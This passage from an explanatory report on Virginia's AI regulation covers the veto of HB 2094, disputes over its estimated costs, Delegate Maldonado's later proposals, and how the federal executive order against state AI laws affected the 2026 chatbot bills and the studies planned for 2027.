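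The order was not a substitute for HB 2094, because the two covered different organizations. HB 2094 excluded government bodies, while the order does not regulate private landlords or lenders without state contracts. Companies that sell to both agencies and private customers might apply the state's standards to all their products, but the order does not require this. Maldonado considered the task force helpful but wanted rules that "don't expire depending on who's in office," according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025). Youngkin was then in the last year of his term.

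After the veto, Maldonado said in a statement to Pluribus News that she was disappointed and that the bill "would have ensured that artificial intelligence could not be used to discriminate" in housing, health care, education and other areas. This overstated the bill's protections, because it required reasonable care and did not guarantee a result. That was one of the consumer groups' main complaints.

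### The $30 million figure

Some accounts of the veto say that HB 2094 would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million. The law firm Jackson Lewis put this figure between two sentences about Youngkin's message in *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (National Law Review, 2025), so a reader could easily think it was his, but the message contains no dollar figure. Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, attributed the same estimate to unnamed "industry analysts." Neither firm identified a study or explained a method.

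The "nearly $30 million" figure may be a mistake for $290 million, the Chamber of Progress's estimate. CIO Dive dates that analysis to February 2025, and Kovacevich used the number in his opinion piece. A misplaced decimal point would turn $290 million into $29 million. No document confirms this, and the smaller figure could have come from a separate estimate.

The larger number is not much easier to assess, because neither Kovacevich nor CIO Dive explains how many companies the analysis counted, what it assumed each would spend, or whether the total was annual. The number equals about 17% of Kovacevich's $1.71 billion valuation of Virginia's whole AI sector, although some of the cost would presumably have fallen on landlords, employers and other businesses outside that sector.

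The Virginia Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that opposed the bill, separately estimated the cost at $10,000 to $500,000 a year for a small business and possibly more than $10 million for a large corporation. Reaching $290 million would take 29,000 businesses at $10,000 each, or 580 at $500,000. Estimates this far apart are of little use without a count of the businesses the bill would have covered.

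The best-documented cost of the bill is the cost to the state. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget reported that the attorney general's office would need three more staff members, at $425,475 a year from fiscal year 2027. This figure excludes any spending by businesses.

### Did lobbying cause the veto?

Youngkin's reasons closely resemble those in the letters he received. The U.S. Chamber had emphasized existing laws and small businesses, and ALEC Action had praised Executive Order 30. R Street had quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off," and Youngkin wrote that HB 2094 risked stifling the industry "as it is taking off."

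These similarities are not evidence that the letters changed his mind. The arguments were common in debates over AI regulation, and a Republican governor who promoted his record on business could have reached the same view without the letters. His veto message names no outside group. Before the bill passed, Maldonado told Pluribus News she had heard Youngkin was aware of some industry concerns. On March 19, five days before the veto, his spokesperson told the Washington Examiner only that he was still reviewing many of the 900 bills on his desk.

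CSIS instead attributes the veto to the state's "Republican majority" and the Trump administration's opposition to regulation. The first explanation is wrong, since Democrats controlled both chambers of the legislature. The second is plausible, and *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (Andrews, 2025) also notes that the decision matched the priorities of the White House and the Republican Congress. But Youngkin did not mention federal policy in his veto message, so its influence on him is an inference.

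### Why an override was out of reach

Overriding the veto required 67 votes in the House, so all 51 Democrats would have needed 16 Republicans to join them. Only one Republican had supported the bill on February 20. In the Senate, an override required 27 votes, so all 21 Democrats would have needed six Republicans, and no Republican senator had voted for the bill.

Overriding a veto in Virginia takes two-thirds of the members present, so absences could have lowered the threshold, but not by enough to matter in practice. The bill's 52 House supporters would have made up two-thirds only if 22 other members had stayed away, and the Senate would have needed nine absences. The consumer groups' opposition also left Maldonado without some of the allies who might have pressed for an override.

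The House sustained the veto when the legislature reconvened on April 2, according to the action histories from Plural and VPAP (2025). An override required both chambers, so this ended the bill.

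## What has Maldonado argued about AI regulation, and what followed the veto?

Maldonado kept sponsoring AI bills after the veto. Over the next year, her reasons for regulating AI changed little, but she planned for each bill to cover less of the economy. Federal resistance came to matter more than the governor's.

### Her views before and after the veto

In her interview with Pluribus News while HB 2094 was pending, Maldonado mainly argued that legislators must not put off regulating AI as they had put off regulating social media. She compared discrimination by AI to redlining, the practice of refusing loans in minority neighborhoods, and said such discrimination happens because people don't check in advance that a process is fair. The check she wanted was fairly modest. If a hiring tool's shortlist included nobody from a particular group, the company would have to find out why, but it would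 not have to conclude that the tool was wrong.

When the interviewer asked Maldonado why she didn't prefer product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, she answered that AI was "too new to take a liability approach" and that checking it before release was the right thing to do. AI's newness could also count against her approach, because it is hard to list the right precautions before knowing which harms to expect. HB 2094 was closer to liability law than she implied, since the "reasonable care" it required is also the usual test for negligence. But the bill's duties would have applied before anyone suffered harm.

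Maldonado would have preferred a federal law, and said states were acting because Congress was not. She wanted guardrails to be "breathable and flexible," but not so flexible that companies could escape responsibility. She conceded that without a private right of action, some people would always call the bill too friendly to industry.

Maldonado spoke to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) on November 14, 2025. Democrats had just won the governorship and kept both chambers, so a new version of HB 2094 would no longer face a Republican veto. She still did not call for a general private right of action. "I think we have to be careful," she said, noting that Democrats had lost their last period of full control after quickly passing a lot of legislation. But she thought private lawsuits might be appropriate when minors use companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship.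 She also expected more debate about whether the attorney general should be responsible for enforcement.

She was also cautious about audits, saying that industry did not yet have enough people with the skills to audit AI systems and that "we've got to build that," including through partnerships between government and business. The shortage she described is a practical reason for the Senate's removal of outside audits from HB 2094, since a company that cannot find a qualified auditor cannot use an audit as a defense.

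In early 2025, Maldonado said the bill focused first on developers and their testing. By November she was putting disclosure first and taking a narrower approach, which she attributed to federal threats to block state AI laws. She wanted people to know what data companies collected and how they used it, and to have a say in whether companies used it to train large language models. She still wanted protections in place before harm occurred, but no longer planned to apply them to nine kinds of decision at once.

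### HB 2124 and the health care bill

Youngkin had already signed HB 2124, Maldonado's bill on defamation by AI-generated content, when he vetoed HB 2094. It is less clear when and on what terms HB 2124 took effect. Defamation law helps people after someone has made a false statement about them, so it would not have replaced HB 2094, which would have required companies to look for discrimination before using a system.

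Maldonado told Fisher Phillips that she would bring back a smaller version of HB 2094 in 2026 that would cover only health care and include some form of impact assessment. She also planned about a dozen other technology bills, three bills on chatbots, and legislation on the use of personal data to train AI.

Maldonado probably never filed the health care version. VPAP's *Michelle Maldonado* lists 15 of her 2026 bills, numbered between HB 635 and HB 672, and none matches her description. Neither Cardinal News (2026) nor Williams Mullen's *General Assembly “Hot Topic” Bills* (2026) mentions such a bill in its account of the session. She could still have filed it under a number outside that range, and neither account covers every bill.

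The closest match on VPAP's list is HB 668, on the use of AI by mental health providers. Another of her bills, HB 669, dealt with chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. VPAP marks both as killed. Judging by their titles, neither was an anti-discrimination bill like HB 2094. A successor limited to health care would also have had much less to regulate if it kept HB 2094's exemption for many health care organizations.

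### The federal order and the broadband money

On December 11, 2025, a month after the Fisher Phillips interview, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sought to discourage state AI laws and replace them with a national policy. Meeting papers published with the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026) describe how the order was supposed to work. The Justice Department would sue over state laws that conflicted with it. The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state laws and cut off certain broadband funds to the states that had them. Two other federal agencies would issue policies that could override state rules. The order could not repeal a state law by itself.

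The order named only one state law, Colorado's, and said its ban on "differential treatment or impact" might force AI models to produce false results. HB 2094 defined algorithmic discrimination in nearly the same words, so a reintroduced version would have been an obvious target.

VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) puts the state's total allocation from the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) at close to $1.5 billion. The order threatened only the program's "non-deployment funds," the money left after states have paid for internet connections. According to Cardinal News, that could be more than $800 million in Virginia, for purposes such as cellular service in areas without a signal. The order did not direct the Commerce Department to withhold the other $700 million or so, which was for the connections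 themselves.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to write its AI policy into law. Its proposed framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which could rule out HB 2094's duties for developers. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, and set rules for their own use of AI. In April, Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, co-sponsored a narrower bill on data privacy. It would require companies to disclose when they use AI for consequential decisions, as HB 2094 would have done in some cases.

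### Hayes's tests and the chatbot bill

Delegate Cliff Hayes, a Democrat from Chesapeake, leads JCOTS and chairs the House technology committee, where many of the 2026 AI bills stopped. Like every other House Democrat, he had voted for HB 2094. In February 2026 he said an AI bill had to pass three tests:

- It could not conflict with Virginia's privacy law.
- It could not have a significant cost unless the state budget provided for it.
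- It could not put the federal broadband money at risk.

HB 2094 might have passed the first test, since it borrowed some terms from that law. To pass the second, it would have needed budget money for the attorney general's three extra staff members. The third would have been the hardest because the bill so closely resembled Colorado's act.

Maldonado's main chatbot bill, HB 635, did not get through the committee. According to the Joint Commission's papers, it would have prohibited companies from offering companion chatbots in Virginia unless they were incapable of certain harmful actions. Companies would also have had to remind users that they were not talking to a person and make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thinking. A violation would have been a prohibited practice under the state's consumer protection act, which generally lets people sue over their losses,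 so HB 635 might have allowed the kind of private lawsuit Maldonado had suggested in November.

Maldonado initially thought HB 635 was safe from the federal order, which exempted child safety laws from its plan for national rules. She also doubted that the order was constitutional. On February 12, the White House called a Utah AI bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state's legislators. Utah is a Republican state, and the bill included child protection plans, so Maldonado took the letter as a warning that the exemption might not protect Virginia. But the Utah bill also regulated the most advanced AI models, so it is an imperfect comparison with HB 635.

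Hayes's committee postponed HB 635 until 2027 and recommended that JCOTS study it. Maldonado blamed the "chilling effect of the AI executive order on state actions" and told the committee that the administration's treatment of states was inappropriate and unfair. She told VPM News that the House was trying to be practical about how far to go when the administration might target Virginia.

Senator Saddam Salim, a Democrat whose bill on health insurers' use of AI had the same outcome, told VPM News in February that the concerns about federal funding were real. But by the spring he was telling Cardinal News that legislators were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving slowly. He did not believe his bills would have affected the funds, and said the attorney general could have sued if they had.

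Some evidence supports his view. In September 2025, three months before the order, Hayes was urging a "measured" approach, according to WVTF's *Virginia legislators take first look at possible AI laws* (2025). In February he told VPM News that it was "not always the greatest thing to be first" and that many of the AI bills were technically unsound, so he probably would have held back some of them anyway. Other states also took the risk. The Transparency Coalition's May slides for the Joint Commission on Technology and Science list new chatbot safety laws in Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Nebraska. Utah itself had expanded its chatbot rules for minors.

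But Virginia's legislators had to decide in February without knowing which laws the Commerce Department would call onerous. Its list was due on March 11 and had still not appeared in early May. Hayes applied the tests to his own bills and told VPM News that the bills had failed. The threat to the money seems to have been a real concern for him, even if it wasn't the only one.

The new governor, Abigail Spanberger, was also cautious. A spokesperson told VPM News that her office was working with sponsors so that AI bills accounted for the risk to broadband funds. Many AI bills now failed in the Democratic-controlled legislature, even though Youngkin's departure had removed the most obvious obstacle to a bill like HB 2094.

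### Changes to Colorado's law

Colorado had also retreated from its AI Act, which HB 2094 resembled. In August 2025 it delayed the act's start to June 30, 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's slides. A working group led by Governor Jared Polis then proposed a rewrite that would take effect on January 1, 2027. On May 1, 2026, Colorado legislators introduced SB 26-189 to replace the original act. When Virginia legislators ended their regular session in March, no state had yet enforced a law as broad as HB 2094, so they had no record of such a law's costs or benefits.

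### Studies and plans for 2027

The AI bills that did pass in Virginia mostly directed public bodies to study the technology or write guidance. Williams Mullen lists a new law on AI in schools, which includes a pilot program, and Hayes's HB 797, which is closer to Maldonado's concerns. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires JCOTS to evaluate whether Virginia should create a framework for independent organizations that check AI systems against recognized standards. If JCOTS favors the idea, it must also consider whether the state could license those organizations. Its report was due November 1, 2026.

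Such a framework could help create the auditors Maldonado said were missing. But the study concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, and its instructions do not mention discrimination. An organization that can test whether a system might injure someone might not know how to test whether a tenant-screening score is biased.

JCOTS also studied chatbots. In *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026), JCOTS chief policy analyst Kira Allmann said the commission had received the failed House and Senate bills to explore options for reviving them. JCOTS has only two full-time staff members, which may help explain why it planned to hire a university for the HB 797 study.

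Spanberger took a stronger position in the fall. On September 18, she created a task force to respond to the risks of AI (Tsipursky, 2026, *Virginia's New AI Task Force Should Address How Much Authority Autonomous AI*). In *Executive Order 22 (2026)*, she argues that states must do more "in the absence of federal leadership," which is close to what Maldonado had said in early 2025. The order also creates a policy planning unit, but an executive order does not offer the permanence that Maldonado had wanted from legislation.

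The legislature's watchdog agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), released its own study on October 13. The resolution that began the study, JLARC's *Artificial Intelligence in the Commonwealth* (2025), lists discrimination among the risks of AI and directs staff to identify areas outside government that might need regulation. Much of the coverage focused on the state's use of AI. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reports that JLARC found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk. *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government* (Dickens, 2026) reports that JLARC also wanted more expertise for writing AI laws.

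Youngkin cited Executive Order 30 in his veto message. JLARC's findings weaken that argument, because JLARC criticized the agency that wrote the standards under the order. The findings concern state agencies, so they are much weaker evidence on whether private landlords, lenders and employers need new rules.

Hayes said in October that Virginia will regulate AI in 2027 (Kutner, 2026, *Delegate*). Several lawmakers from Southwest Virginia also told Dickens that they expected action that year. The clearest plans concern chatbots. *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots* (Thompson, 2026) reported on October 9 that lawmakers had approved priorities for regulating them, focused on child safety, parental controls and mental health. HB 635 addresses some of the same issues, and Maldonado can pursue it again in 2027 because the committee postponed the bill instead of rejecting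 it.
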